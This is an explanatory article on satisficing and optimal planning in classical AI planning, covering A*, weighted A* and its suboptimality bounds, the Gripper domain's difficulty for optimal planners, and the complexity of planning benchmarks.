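# Satisficing and optimal planning in classical AI planning and heuristic search

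## What planners search for and what counts as good enough

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a course of action before carrying any of it out. A planner is a program that takes a description of the world, a list of available actions and a goal, and either returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal or reports that none exists. Researchers want one planner to handle many applications, such as scheduling photographs for an Earth-observation satellite, running an automated greenhouse or solving a game of FreeCell, given a description of each. *What is Planning?* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) connects this ambition with the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell created in 1959. Simon also coined the word "satisficing" for choosing what is good enough, and planning researchers adopted the word but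 changed its meaning.

Classical planning is the simplest form of planning. One agent acts, nothing else changes the world, each action has a single predictable result, the agent knows the state of the world completely, and the planner finishes before the first action starts. Even so, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

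### Tasks, plans and costs

A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal condition and a set of actions with costs. A domain is a family of such tasks, such as all tasks that involve rearranging blocks on a table. *Planning and Optimization* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) defines the parts of a task in propositional logic. A state assigns true or false to each of a finite set of variables. An action has a precondition that must hold before the agent can use it, an effect that changes some of the variables, and a cost of zero or more. The goal is a logical formula, and every state that satisfies it is a goal state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. Its cost C is the sum of its action costs, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan for the task.

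Their small example has two trucks, one package and two locations, L and R. Four true-or-false variables record where the trucks and the package are, which gives 16 states. Moving a truck costs 5, and loading and unloading cost 1 each. The package starts at L, both trucks start at R, and the package has to end up at R. A cheapest plan is to drive a truck to L, load the package, drive back and unload, for a total cost C* of 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 12. Either truck can make the trip, so there are two cheapest plans.

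Rules for accepting a plan are easier to compare on a task whose plans differ more in cost. Suppose a delivery robot has five valid plans for taking a parcel from a depot to an office, not counting plans that revisit a state. Plan A costs 10, B costs 11, C costs 14, D costs 20 and E costs 40. The optimal cost C* is 10, so the suboptimality of a plan, the ratio C/C*, is 1 for plan A, 1.1 for B, 1.4 for C, 2 for D and 4 for E.

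### Searching by expanding nodes

The states of a task and the actions between them form a graph, and a plan is a path through it. In the blocks domain, three blocks give 13 states, few enough to draw, but ten blocks give about 59 million and eighteen give more than 10^17. Some standard benchmarks have more than 10^200 reachable states. A planner therefore builds only the part of the graph it needs. It starts with a node for the initial state and expands it by generating a new node for every state one action away. It adds the new nodes to a list of open nodes, picks one from the list to expand next, and repeats this until it picks a node that satisfies the goal. The number of expansions is the usual measure of effort.

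Much depends on the order in which a planner expands nodes. Let g(n) be the cost of the path found so far to node n. Dijkstra's algorithm always expands the node with the lowest g(n), and it returns a lowest-cost plan. Kvarnström (2019), in *General Search Strategies*, illustrates the drawback with 400 blocks that lie on a table and must be stacked into one tower. The solution is obvious to a person, but if all actions cost the same, Dijkstra's algorithm first works through every plan that stacks fewer than 400 blocks, which no conceivable computer could finish.

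The algorithm has no estimate of how far it is from a goal. A heuristic h(n) estimates the cost from node n to a goal, and it is admissible if it never overestimates that cost. A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, expands the open node with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n), the estimated cost of a whole plan through n. Greedy best-first search ignores g(n), the cost of reaching n, and expands the open node with the lowest h(n). Thayer and Ruml, in *Suboptimal Search*, credit it to work by Doran and Michie from 1966.

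A graph with only two of the robot's plans, A and C, is enough to show the difference:

```
depot --2--> corridor  --8--> office    (plan A, cost 10)
depot --5--> courtyard --9--> office    (plan C, cost 14)
```

Suppose the heuristic estimates a remaining cost of 6 from the corridor, 4 from the courtyard and 0 from the office. The corridor and courtyard estimates are below the true remaining costs of 8 and 9, so the heuristic is admissible.

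| Node | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Courtyard | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Office, through the corridor | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Office, through the courtyard | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Greedy best-first search expands the depot and then the courtyard, because 4 is less than 6, and reaches the office from there. It returns plan C after two expansions. A* also starts with the depot but then expands the corridor, whose f is 8, and finds a path to the office that costs 10. It cannot return that path yet, because the courtyard is still open with f = 9 and a plan of cost 9 might run through it. A* expands the courtyard, finds that the route through it costs 14, and returns plan A. The third expansion was needed only to establish that no plan has a lower cost.

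The same reasoning gives the general guarantee. Until A* finishes, some open node lies on an optimal path, and A* has already found a lowest-cost path to that node. Since h never overestimates, the node's f is at most C*, so the lowest f among the open nodes is also at most C*. When a goal node has the lowest f, its cost therefore cannot exceed C*. However, A* must expand every node it can reach whose f stays below C*, however unpromising the node looks. For this reason, Ruml's 2024 tutorial *Suboptimal Heuristic Search* describes the heuristic in A* as a means of procrastination or pruning more than of guidance.

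Finding an optimal plan can take much more than one extra expansion. In the blocks domain, a planner can find some plan in time proportional to the number of blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the towers the goal requires. Finding a shortest plan is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for it. Kvarnström calls guaranteeing optimality "sometimes useful, always expensive". Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Overview of Classical Planning Algorithms (Part 1)*, warn students that many tasks are trivial if any plan will do and impossibly hard if the plan must be optimal, and that the best techniques for the two problems hardly overlap.

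### Two meanings of satisficing

Simon had made a similar complaint about economics in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978). He considered a decision maker who has to search for alternatives instead of starting with a list of them. Under the classical theory, this person should weigh the effort of searching further against the likely gain at every step. Simon objected that nobody can make the estimates this requires in a situation already too complex for full optimization. He proposed a simpler procedure, in which the decision maker forms an aspiration for how good an alternative to find and chooses the first one that meets it. The aspiration level rises where good alternatives are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

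Suppose a planner finds the robot's plans in the order D, C, B, A, E, and its operator will accept a cost of 12 or less. Under Simon's rule, the planner rejects D and C, accepts B at cost 11, and stops before finding A. A satisficing planner in the planning field's sense stops at D, because any valid plan is enough. Kvarnström explains that satisficing in general means searching until an alternative meets a threshold of acceptability, whereas in planning there is typically no well-defined threshold, and the word covers any kind of non-optimal planning. The formal definition in Helmert and Röger also requires only a plan, or the answer that none exists, and leaves out cost.

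Researchers use "satisficing" in slightly different ways. Helmert and Röger add in their overview that satisficing planning prefers lower-cost plans. Wissow, Yu and Ruml (2024), in *Tunable Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, use the word as another name for "agile" search, which aims to find any solution as fast as possible. A planner that improves on its first plan finds a lower-cost plan but does not find the first one any sooner. The International Planning Competition judges plan cost and speed in separate tracks.

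Simon also argued in his lecture that a decision maker can satisfice either by finding the optimum for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. His example of the first was a production-planning method he had developed with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. It assumed that all of a company's cost functions were quadratic, which made the optimal decision rule easy to compute. The rule was optimal for the assumed costs but at best satisfactory for the company. Optimal planners have the same limitation. A* proves that a plan has the lowest total cost under the task description, but that plan may not be the best in practice if the description's costs are inaccurate.

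Simon and planning researchers both don't insist on the best solution because they want to save computation, which is satisficing for tractability. One could also accept a less effective plan to limit what an agent does to the world, which is satisficing for restraint. An argument for the first doesn't by itself support the second, since a plan that was quick to find may be as drastic as any other.

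### What each setting minimizes and what it holds fixed

Between "the cheapest plan, with proof" and "any plan at all" lie several other requests one can make of a search. Ruml sorts them by what the search minimizes and what limit it must respect. He labels the list his own "very biased view", and he is open about preferring suboptimal search, but the division is clear and useful. Six of his settings are these, applied to the robot's plans:

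| Setting | Minimizes | Holds fixed | Plans it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Plan cost | No limit on time | A |
| Greedy | Solving time | No limit on cost | A, B, C, D, E |
| Bounded-suboptimal, w = 1.5 | Solving time | Cost at most 1.5 times C*, here 15 | A, B, C |
| Bounded-cost, budget 12 | Solving time | Cost at most 12 | A, B |
| Contract | Plan cost | A deadline announced in advance | Any of the five; ideally the cheapest that the search can find in time |
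| Anytime | Plan cost, by successive improvements | No deadline announced in advance | Any of the five at first; A if the search runs long enough |

"Greedy" refers to the aim of finding a solution quickly, and greedy best-first search is only one way of pursuing it. This algorithm expands the node with the lowest estimated remaining cost, but when actions differ in cost, that node may not be the fewest actions from the goal. For example, it would choose a node with an estimate of 4 over one with an estimate of 5, even if the first is two actions from the goal and the second is only one. Speedy search instead orders nodes by the estimated number of remaining actions. Wissow and colleagues report that it often finds solutions sooner than greedy best-first search when action costs vary.

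The two bounded settings differ in what the user has to know. A bound of w = 1.5 is relative to C*, which is unknown when the search begins, but weighted A* stays within the bound by multiplying an admissible h by w. If a task has any plan, the relative bound allows at least the cheapest one. A budget B is an absolute number and can be impossible to meet. With a budget of 9, the robot has no acceptable plan, and a bounded-cost search should report failure. A rule's slack is the difference between C* and the highest cost it allows. The slack is 5 for the factor of 1.5 and 2 for the budget of 12.

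Bounded-cost search is thus closer to Simon's satisficing than "satisficing planning" is. It accepts the first plan that falls within an explicit budget, although that budget stays where the user set it, while Simon's aspiration levels change with experience. In both bounded settings, the search minimizes solving time, not plan cost. With w = 1.5, the bound excludes plans D and E but does not favour A over C. Which of the three remaining plans the algorithm returns depends on the order in which it expands nodes.

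Contract and anytime search put the limit on time. Suppose a search can reach plan C after one second, a better plan B after five, and the best plan, A, after sixty. An anytime search returns C, then replaces it with B and later with A, and the user gets the latest plan when they stop the search. A contract search with a ten-second deadline need not produce C; it should spend all ten seconds finding B. Deadline-Aware Search, which Ruml published with Austin Dionne and Jordan Thayer in 2011, works this way. Like A*, it takes the open node with the lowest f, but it sets the node aside if the goal seems too many steps away to reach in the time left. It estimates this by measuring how many other expansions usually come between generating a node and expanding it.

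Ruml lists four further settings, which include real-time search, utility-based search and situated planning. Real-time search must return the next action, rather than a whole plan, within a fixed time. Utility-based search maximizes a function of plan cost and planning time. Situated planning is the special case of utility-based search in which the aim is to reach the goal as early as possible. If the robot's costs are in minutes, and finding plan C takes three minutes while finding the optimal plan, A, takes eight, then C delivers the parcel after 17 minutes and A after 18.

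The fourth, tunable search, lets the user trade solution cost against search time with a parameter, without guaranteeing either. Wissow and colleagues argue that practitioners often want this when they run weighted A*, because they raise the weight until the search is fast enough and do not care about the bound. Their algorithm, Speed*, adds a weighted estimate of the remaining number of actions to f and enforces no bound. On standard search benchmarks it often outperformed weighted A* and RR-d, the leading bounded-suboptimal algorithm. They attribute part of the difference to the overhead of enforcing a bound, which can slow the search even when the bound is as loose as the user likes.

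## Why planners solve Gripper easily but rarely optimally

In the Gripper domain, a robot with two arms has to carry n balls from one room to another. It can pick up a ball with a free arm, put down a ball it holds, and move between the rooms. All actions count equally, so an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions. Gripper appeared in the first International Planning Competition in 1998, and researchers still test planners on it.

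A shortest plan is easy to write down. Helmert (2006) gives the procedure in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*: pick up two balls, move, put both down, go back, and repeat until no balls are left. For an even number n of balls, this takes 3n − 1 actions. It is also easy to prove that no plan is shorter. Each ball needs one pick-up and one put-down, for 2n actions, and the robot has to cross with balls at least n/2 times and return at least n/2 − 1 times, for another n − 1. With 4 balls, C* is 11. A robot that uses only one arm needs 4n − 1 actions, or 15 with 4 balls, so its plans are about a third longer than necessary.

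The satisficing planner HSP found plans of this second kind. According to *BDD-based reasoning in the fluent calculus*, HSP was the only planner in the 1998 competition to solve every Gripper task, and it did so without using the second arm. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2007) reported that neither of two leading optimal planners could solve more than 8 of the 20 standard tasks within reasonable time and memory limits. The satisficing planner FF solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. The optimal planners' heuristics did not seem to help much, since breadth-first search, which uses no heuristic, quickly solved the same 8 tasks.

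Optimal planners that use A* still do badly on Gripper. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, gave each planner 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task:

| Planner | Aim | Gripper tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search without a heuristic | Optimal | 9 of 30 |
| A* with the LM-cut heuristic | Optimal | 8 of 30 |
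| Scorpion | Optimal | 7 of 30 |
| SymK | Optimal | 30 of 30 |
| Moose | Optimal | 27 of 30 |
| LAMA | Satisficing | 65 of 90 |
| Moose | Satisficing | 90 of 90 |

Scorpion was the best single planner in the optimal track of the 2023 competition, yet it solved two fewer tasks than search without a heuristic. The satisficing tasks were a separate and much larger set, with up to 48,500 balls. Chen and colleagues' planner, Moose, learns rules from small training tasks. It follows these rules for satisficing planning, and for optimal planning it uses them to restrict which actions SymK may consider. In practice, the restrictions aren't guaranteed to keep an optimal plan available, but every plan Moose returned in the optimal tests was optimal.

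### A heuristic that is wrong by one step

Helmert and Röger examined whether poor heuristics explain the difficulty of solving Gripper optimally by working out what A* would have to do with an almost perfect one. Let h*(s) be the cost of the cheapest path from state s to a goal. Their heuristic, h* − c, underestimates this cost by a constant c but never goes below 0. This is a very generous assumption, because computing the heuristic this way would require solving the task first.

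Helmert and Röger counted the states that A* can reach with f below C*, because A* must expand all of them. Their count is a lower bound because it leaves out states with f equal to C*, and A* usually expands some of those too.

Suppose c is 1. For any non-goal state on a shortest plan, g + h* equals C*, so f equals C* − 1 and A* must expand the state. Gripper has many shortest plans because the robot can take the balls in any order and with either arm. There are 384 with 4 balls and about 1.4 × 10^18 with 16. A* merges paths that lead to the same state, so its effort depends on the number of states on these plans, which is also large.

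The total number of reachable states for n balls is

S = 2(2^n + 2n·2^(n−1) + n(n−1)·2^(n−2)).

The 2 in front stands for the two rooms the robot can be in. The terms in brackets cover the cases where it carries zero, one and two balls. In the middle term, for example, there are n choices of ball and 2 choices of arm, and each of the other n − 1 balls can be in either room. With n = 4, S is 2(16 + 64 + 48) = 256.

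To find how many of these states lie on a shortest plan, we can treat any ball the robot holds as being in the robot's room. If n is even, a shortest plan always moves balls in pairs, so each room always has an even number of balls. This is true of half of the states, or 128. A* can skip only three of them: the goal state, and the two states in which all the balls are in one room and the robot is in the other. It must expand the remaining S/2 − 3 = 125.

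The shortest plans through states with an odd number of balls in each room are two actions longer than optimal. If c is 2, these states have f = C*, so the count stays at 125. If c is 3, their f drops to C* − 1 and A* has to expand them too. It can then skip only the 2n + 2 states that take C* or more actions to reach, so it must expand 246 of the 256 states.

| Balls | C* | Reachable states | A* must expand, c = 1 | A* must expand, c = 3 |
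|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 10 | 29 | 68,608 | 34,301 | 68,586 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

Helmert and Röger also counted the states by running searches on the tasks with 4 to 16 balls, and the counts matched the formula. A* does even worse when the number of balls is odd, because one trip then carries a single ball. That can be any of the trips, so nearly every state lies on some shortest plan. With 5 balls and a heuristic error of 1, A* must expand 701 of 704 states.

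So on a task whose shortest plan has 47 actions, A* with a heuristic that is off by 3 expands almost as many states as breadth-first search. This also makes Scorpion's result less surprising, since computing a heuristic takes time, which a planner recovers only by expanding fewer states. Each standard task has two more balls than the one before. The eighth has 18 balls and about 50 million reachable states, and the twentieth has 42 balls and about 4 × 10^15.

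Helmert and Röger proved results similar to those for Gripper in two other domains, one in which a lift carries passengers and the blocks domain. In one of their blocks examples, the top block of a tower has to go to the bottom. With a heuristic error of 1, A* must expand at least 254 states for a tower of 8 blocks and 2,605,384 for a tower of 14.

### Finding a plan and proving it optimal

Helmert and Röger concluded that the main difficulty in optimal planning is proving that no shorter plan exists, rather than finding the optimal plan. With 16 balls, a planner could find a 47-action plan almost at once and still have to examine five million states to rule out a 46-action plan. FF never has to rule out shorter plans. The counting argument at the start of this section does so in a few lines for any even n, but A* can only use such an argument if somebody builds it into the heuristic, and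 that heuristic must be exact.

For Gripper, a programmer could write such a heuristic, because the true remaining cost depends only on a few counts. With c = 0, no state has f below C*, and A* can go straight to a goal if it breaks ties well. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a heuristic for each domain, along with a computer-checked proof that it never overestimates. A* with these heuristics solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, none of them from Gripper, while Scorpion solved 221. In domains where optimal planning is NP-hard, no fast algorithm can compute an exact heuristic unless P = NP, and Helmert and Röger point out that the same holds for almost perfect heuristics in the benchmarks they considered.

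Their theorem covers A* and other algorithms that rely only on expanding nodes and an admissible heuristic, but not planners that use other information to discard states or that avoid handling states one by one.

Symmetry reduction is the most natural way to make Gripper easier to solve optimally. *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* (2024) uses the domain to illustrate why planners need it, since the balls are interchangeable but an ordinary search explores all the equivalent shortest paths. A planner can detect such symmetries by converting the task description into a coloured graph and running a program that finds the graph's symmetries. If it then treats the balls as identical, and the arms too, it only needs to record the robot's room, the number of balls the robot holds and the number in each room. With n balls, this leaves 6n states. For 16 balls, the planner has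 96 states instead of about ten million and still finds a shortest plan.

Symbolic search represents a whole set of states with one compact logical structure and expands the set in a single operation. *BDD-based reasoning in the fluent calculus* describes BDDPLAN, a planner that used symbolic breadth-first search in 2000 to find shortest plans for even the hardest Gripper tasks from the 1998 competition. SymK, which solved all 30 tasks in the 2025 tests, is also a symbolic planner. SAT planning, another exception, translates the question of whether a plan of a given length exists into a logical formula for a general-purpose solver. Helmert and Röger's lower bound does not apply to this method, but this does not guarantee that it is fast.

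### How hard the two problems are in theory

Computer scientists compare the difficulty of satisficing and optimal planning by studying two yes-or-no questions: whether a task has any plan, and whether it has a plan of cost at most K. Bylander proved in 1994 that both are PSPACE-complete. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *B7. Computational Complexity of Planning*, show how the questions are related. A task with v true-or-false variables has 2^v states, and a plan never needs to visit a state twice, so any solvable task has a plan with at most 2^v − 1 actions. Asking whether a plan exists is therefore the same as asking whether one exists within a very large cost limit.

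The budget question is in PSPACE because a program can guess a plan one action at a time while storing only the current state and the remaining budget. Deciding whether any plan exists is already as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because a planning task can simulate any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory. The variables record the memory's contents, and each action carries out one step of the computation. So in general, giving up optimality does not make the worst case any easier.

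*New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) discusses five competition domains (Depot, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite and Zenotravel) in which a planner can find a plan in polynomial time by achieving one goal after another. In all five, deciding whether a plan exists within a given number of actions is NP-complete. Chen and colleagues tried the one-goal-at-a-time approach on 38 domains, taking the goals in random order and finding an optimal plan for each in turn. It worked on all 20 Gripper tasks and on about half of the 1,184 tasks for which the procedure finished.

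Gripper does not have this gap, since the simple procedure above finds an optimal plan in polynomial time. A*'s difficulty with Gripper therefore comes from the algorithm rather than the domain. In Driverlog, no algorithm can solve every task optimally in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Where optimal plans are hard to find, a planner might still guarantee a near-optimal one. *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks*, by Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger, classifies the domains of the first four planning competitions by how strong a guarantee is possible. The classes are nested, so the table lists each domain under the smallest class it belongs to, assuming P ≠ NP.

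| Class | What the class requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PO | A polynomial-time algorithm finds an optimal plan | Gripper |
| APX | A polynomial-time algorithm stays within a constant factor of C* | Logistics |
| poly-APX | A polynomial-time algorithm stays within a factor that may grow polynomially with the size of the task | Driverlog |
| NPO | An algorithm that guessed every choice correctly would find an optimal plan in polynomial time | Mystery |

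A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. The domain Schedule, in which machines process objects, is also in PO, but Helmert estimates that his algorithm for it would take time proportional to about n^614,400.

In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. Helmert gives an algorithm that collects the packages by truck, takes them between the airports with one airplane, and delivers them by truck. The plan has no unnecessary loading or unloading, at most twice the minimum number of movements, and no more movements than loading and unloading actions. In the worst case, it has m movements and m other actions, while an optimal plan has at least m/2 movements and m other actions, so the suboptimality ratio is at most 2m/1.5m = 4/3. A better algorithm may improve on this factor, but no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to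 1 unless P = NP.

Driverlog adds drivers, who have to walk to the trucks. One long walk can give a driver access to trucks that serve several packages, and a near-optimal plan has to pick a small set of walks that together serve them all. This is a version of the set cover problem, so assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan within a constant factor of optimal. Weighted A* guarantees a plan within a factor w of optimal, so it must take more than polynomial time on some Driverlog tasks, however large w is.

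In Mystery, vehicles use up limited fuel, and even finding some plan is NP-hard. Helmert suggests that limiting fuel is like limiting plan length, which makes finding any plan similar to finding an optimal one. Airport, where aircraft move along taxiways and can block each other, is harder still. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and some tasks have only plans with exponentially many actions, so just writing one down takes exponential time.

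The practical gap also varies between domains. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) reports how many tasks the satisficing planner LAMA solved in domains that Pereira and colleagues used to test optimal planners. Each domain has 90 tasks. The results come from separate experiments, so only large differences mean much.

| Domain | LAMA, satisficing | Scorpion, optimal | LeanPlan, optimal |
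|---|---|---|---|
| Miconic | 90 | 40 | 37 |
| Satellite | 89 | 27 | 25 |
| Rovers | 70 | 17 | 18 |
| Ferry | 69 | 19 | 29 |
| Blocksworld | 61 | 11 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 35 | 9 | 16 |
| Floortile | 11 | 20 | 20 |

In Floortile, where robots paint a floor, both optimal planners solved more tasks than LAMA, the reverse of the usual order. Achieving one goal at a time also fails in this domain. When Chen and colleagues tried it on 40 tasks, it produced no valid plans.

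## Weighted A* and plans within a fixed factor of the cheapest

Weighted A* is a version of A* for users who can accept a plan that costs somewhat more than the cheapest. It expands the open node with the lowest g(n) + w·h(n), where the user chooses the weight w ≥ 1. With w = 1, this is ordinary A*. A larger weight gives the estimated remaining cost more influence relative to the cost so far, so the search turns sooner to nodes that look close to a goal. If h is admissible, weighted A* returns a plan that costs at most w·C*.

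This change can avoid nearly all the state expansions that optimal planning requires. In the Gripper task with 16 balls, A* had to expand more than five million states because its heuristic was 1 too low. With the same heuristic and w = 2, weighted A* returns a 47-action plan after fewer than 50 expansions, although the bound would have allowed 94 actions. Each action along a shortest plan adds 1 to g and subtracts 2 from 2h, so g + 2h falls by 1 at every step except the last, and the search keeps following the same path.

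In *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph*, Pohl (1970) wrote the formula as (1 − ω)·g + ω·h, with ω between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − ω gives the modern form, g + w·h, with w = ω/(1 − ω). Setting ω to 0.5 gives A*, and 1 gives greedy best-first search. Pohl stated no limit on how much worse than optimal the paths from a heavily weighted search might be, and warned that they could be "quite circuitous and long". Proofs of the factor-of-w guarantee date from the 1980s, and *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) credits the guarantee to Davis and colleagues in 1988.

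Pohl himself soon wanted a guarantee on solution quality. In *The Avoidance of (Relative) Catastrophe, Heuristic Competence, Genuine Dynamic Weighting*, he reported that a constant heavy weight solved sliding-tile puzzles efficiently but rarely gave solutions near the shortest. He counted an insufficiently good solution as a catastrophe, like running out of time or memory, and argued that in large searches avoiding catastrophe matters more than finding the optimum. He therefore reduced the weight as the search goes deeper, which keeps the solution cost within a factor 1 + ε of optimal. He tested this on a 20-city travelling salesman problem whose shortest tour has length 246. With ε = 0.6, which allows a tour up to 60% longer than the shortest, the search found one less than 6% longer, of length 260, after 53 expansions. The same search without weighting had not finished after 500.

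### Proving the bound

Assume for now that the algorithm puts a state back on the open list whenever it finds a cheaper path to it. As with A*, some open node n then always lies on an optimal plan, and the search has already found a cheapest path to it, of cost g*(n). Suppose the search is about to return a plan of cost C. The heuristic is 0 at a goal, so the goal node's value of g + w·h is simply C. Writing h*(n) for the true remaining cost from n, we get:

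```
C ≤ g(n) + w·h(n)         (1) the search chose the goal ahead of n
  = g*(n) + w·h(n)        (2) the path found to n is a cheapest one
  ≤ g*(n) + w·h*(n)       (3) h never overestimates
  ≤ w·g*(n) + w·h*(n)     (4) w is at least 1
  = w·C*                  (5) n lies on an optimal plan
```

Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, examined this proof to find why w is usually a poor estimate of C/C*. Line 1 loses accuracy when the value of n is far above C, and line 3 when the heuristic underestimates the remaining cost. Line 4 multiplies the cost of reaching n by w, which the algorithm never does. Thayer and Ruml (2008), in *Faster Than Weighted A*, had pointed out that for w above 1 this step is exact only if g*(n) is 0, which in many problems is true only at the start. A fourth loss comes from applying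 the argument only to the last node selected, because it holds for every node the search selects and an earlier one may have had a much higher value than C.

Holte and colleagues illustrate the losses with a small graph:

```
start --2--> A --20--> goal    (cost 22)
start --1--> B --19--> goal    (cost 20)
start --0--> X
```

With w = 10, the nodes have these values:

| Node | g | h | g + 10h |
|---|---|---|---|
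| Start | 0 | 18 | 180 |
| A | 2 | 18 | 182 |
| B | 1 | 19 | 191 |
| X | 0 | 99 | 990 |
| Goal, through A | 22 | 0 | 22 |

The search expands the start and then A, because A's value of 182 is less than B's 191. This puts the goal on the open list with a value of 22, so the search returns the route through A. The optimal route runs through B and costs 20. The search misses it because the estimate for A is 2 too low and the weight magnifies that error, while the estimate for B is exact.

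Here the open node on the optimal plan is B, so the inequalities in the proof become 22 ≤ 191 ≤ 191 ≤ 200. The actual cost is 178 below the bound. Line 1 accounts for 169 of this difference, line 3 for none and line 4 for 9.

### A tighter bound after the search

Once the search has finished, a planner can correct for two of these losses. Let F be the largest value of g + w·h among the nodes that the search selected. In the example, F is 182, the value of A. At the moment of that selection some open node n lay on an optimal plan, so lines 1 to 3 hold with F in place of C. Holte and colleagues then avoid line 4 by writing h*(n) as C* − g*(n):

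```
F ≤ g*(n) + w·(C* − g*(n))
  = w·C* − (w − 1)·g*(n)
  ≤ w·C* − (w − 1)·g_min
```

The planner does not know which open node is n, so the last line replaces g*(n) with g_min, the lowest g of any node open at that moment. Rearranging gives a lower limit on C*, and therefore an upper limit on the suboptimality of the plan:

C/C* ≤ w·C / (F + (w − 1)·g_min)

In the example, X keeps g_min at 0, and the bound is 10 × 22/182 = 220/182, or about 1.2. The true ratio is 22/20 = 1.1, and the bound guaranteed in advance was 10.

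If the heuristic is consistent, meaning that its estimate never falls by more than the cost of the action taken, the planner can get a better bound with a simpler calculation. It divides C by the lowest unweighted f on the open list at the end of the search. Holte and colleagues proved that the result is never worse than their first bound. In the example, B has the lowest f, which is 20, so this bound is exactly 1.1. *Revisiting Suboptimal Search* (Chen, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) reports a search with w = 2 that found a plan costing 100.16. The values of the expanded nodes implied that no plan could cost less than 68.30, so the plan cost at most 1.47 times as much as the cheapest.

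### Ignoring cheaper paths to a state

With a consistent heuristic h, A* never expands a state before finding a cheapest path to it, but weighted A* can, because w·h may be inconsistent even when h is consistent. When weighted A* later finds a cheaper path to a state it has already expanded, it can expand the state again or ignore the new path. Chen and Sturtevant (2021) recount in *Avoiding Re-expansions in Suboptimal Best-First Search* that the literature was long unclear about which it should do. Pohl's original algorithm ignored the new path, while later descriptions implied that it should expand the state again.

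Ignoring the path breaks the proof above, since there may no longer be an open node on an optimal plan with g(n) = g*(n). Thayer, Ruml and Kreis, in *Using Distance Estimates in Heuristic Search*, showed that some open node on the optimal plan always has g(n) ≤ w·g*(n), and that this weaker condition is enough. The condition holds at the start, where both costs are 0. It still holds when the search moves one action along the optimal plan, because the action adds the same cost to g and g*.

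The difficult case is a state n on the optimal plan that the search has already expanded by a costlier route. At that time, an earlier state m on the plan was open and satisfied the condition. Let c be the cost of the optimal path from m to n. Then:

```
g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ g(m) + w·h(m)          the search chose n ahead of m
              ≤ g(m) + w·(c + h(n))    h is consistent
g(n)          ≤ g(m) + w·c             subtract w·h(n) from both sides
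              ≤ w·g*(m) + w·c          m satisfies the condition
              = w·g*(n)                m and n lie on the optimal plan
```

So the costlier route to n was already within the factor w, and the search can keep it. When the search selects a goal, C ≤ g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ w·g*(n) + w·h*(n) = w·C*, as before. In effect, the proof uses the slack in line 4 to allow for the cheaper paths that the search ignores.

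The argument requires a consistent heuristic. Chen and Sturtevant note that without one, re-expansions are necessary to guarantee the bound. This matters in planning because some strong heuristics, including LM-cut, are not always consistent. Carlson, Harabor and Stuckey also found, in *Avoiding Node Re-Expansions Can Break Symmetry Breaking*, that combining the avoidance of re-expansions with methods that skip equivalent routes on a map could make the search miss the goal even though a path existed.

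### When a larger weight slows the search

Users raise the weight to get a plan sooner, but no theorem says that they will. One reason is the cost of re-expansions. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, ran weighted A* on 35,360 pathfinding problems on grid maps with 40% of the cells blocked. The table gives the number of expansions as a multiple of what A* needed:

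| w | Without re-expansions | With re-expansions | Share that were re-expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.52 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.17 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.28 | 91% |

With re-expansions, a weight of 10 made the search more than three times slower than A*, even though it visited far fewer distinct states. Without them, the search did less than a third of A*'s work. Skipping re-expansions raised the average plan cost only slightly, from 12% to 18% above optimal, when the bound allowed 900%.

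Re-expansions are not always this harmful. Chen, Sturtevant and colleagues constructed one graph on which re-expansions save an arbitrarily large amount of work and another on which they make the number of expansions grow with the square of the number of states. In their experiments with a related algorithm, re-expansions severely hurt performance on grid maps, made one version of the sliding-tile puzzle about 30% slower, and made little difference elsewhere.

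A second reason lies in the heuristic. Wilt and Ruml (2012), in *When does Weighted A* Fail?*, found several domains in which raising the weight sped the search up at first and then slowed it down. In two of them, greedy best-first search, which weighted A* approaches as w grows, expanded more nodes than A*. Wilt and Ruml tested several explanations and found that the size of the heuristic's error did not predict where large weights would work well. The error averaged 29% in the Towers of Hanoi, where they did, and 20% in a version of the TopSpin puzzle, where they did not.

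What mattered most was whether a low h meant that few actions remained. The table gives the correlation of h with the true remaining cost and with the true remaining number of actions:

| Domain | Remaining cost | Remaining actions | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | 0.97 | 0.97 | Works well |
| Sliding tiles, equal costs | 0.71 | 0.71 | Works well |
| TopSpin, turning 3 disks | 0.59 | 0.59 | Works well |
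| Sliding tiles, unequal costs | 0.67 | 0.37 | Works badly |
| TopSpin, turning 4 disks | 0.28 | 0.28 | Works badly |
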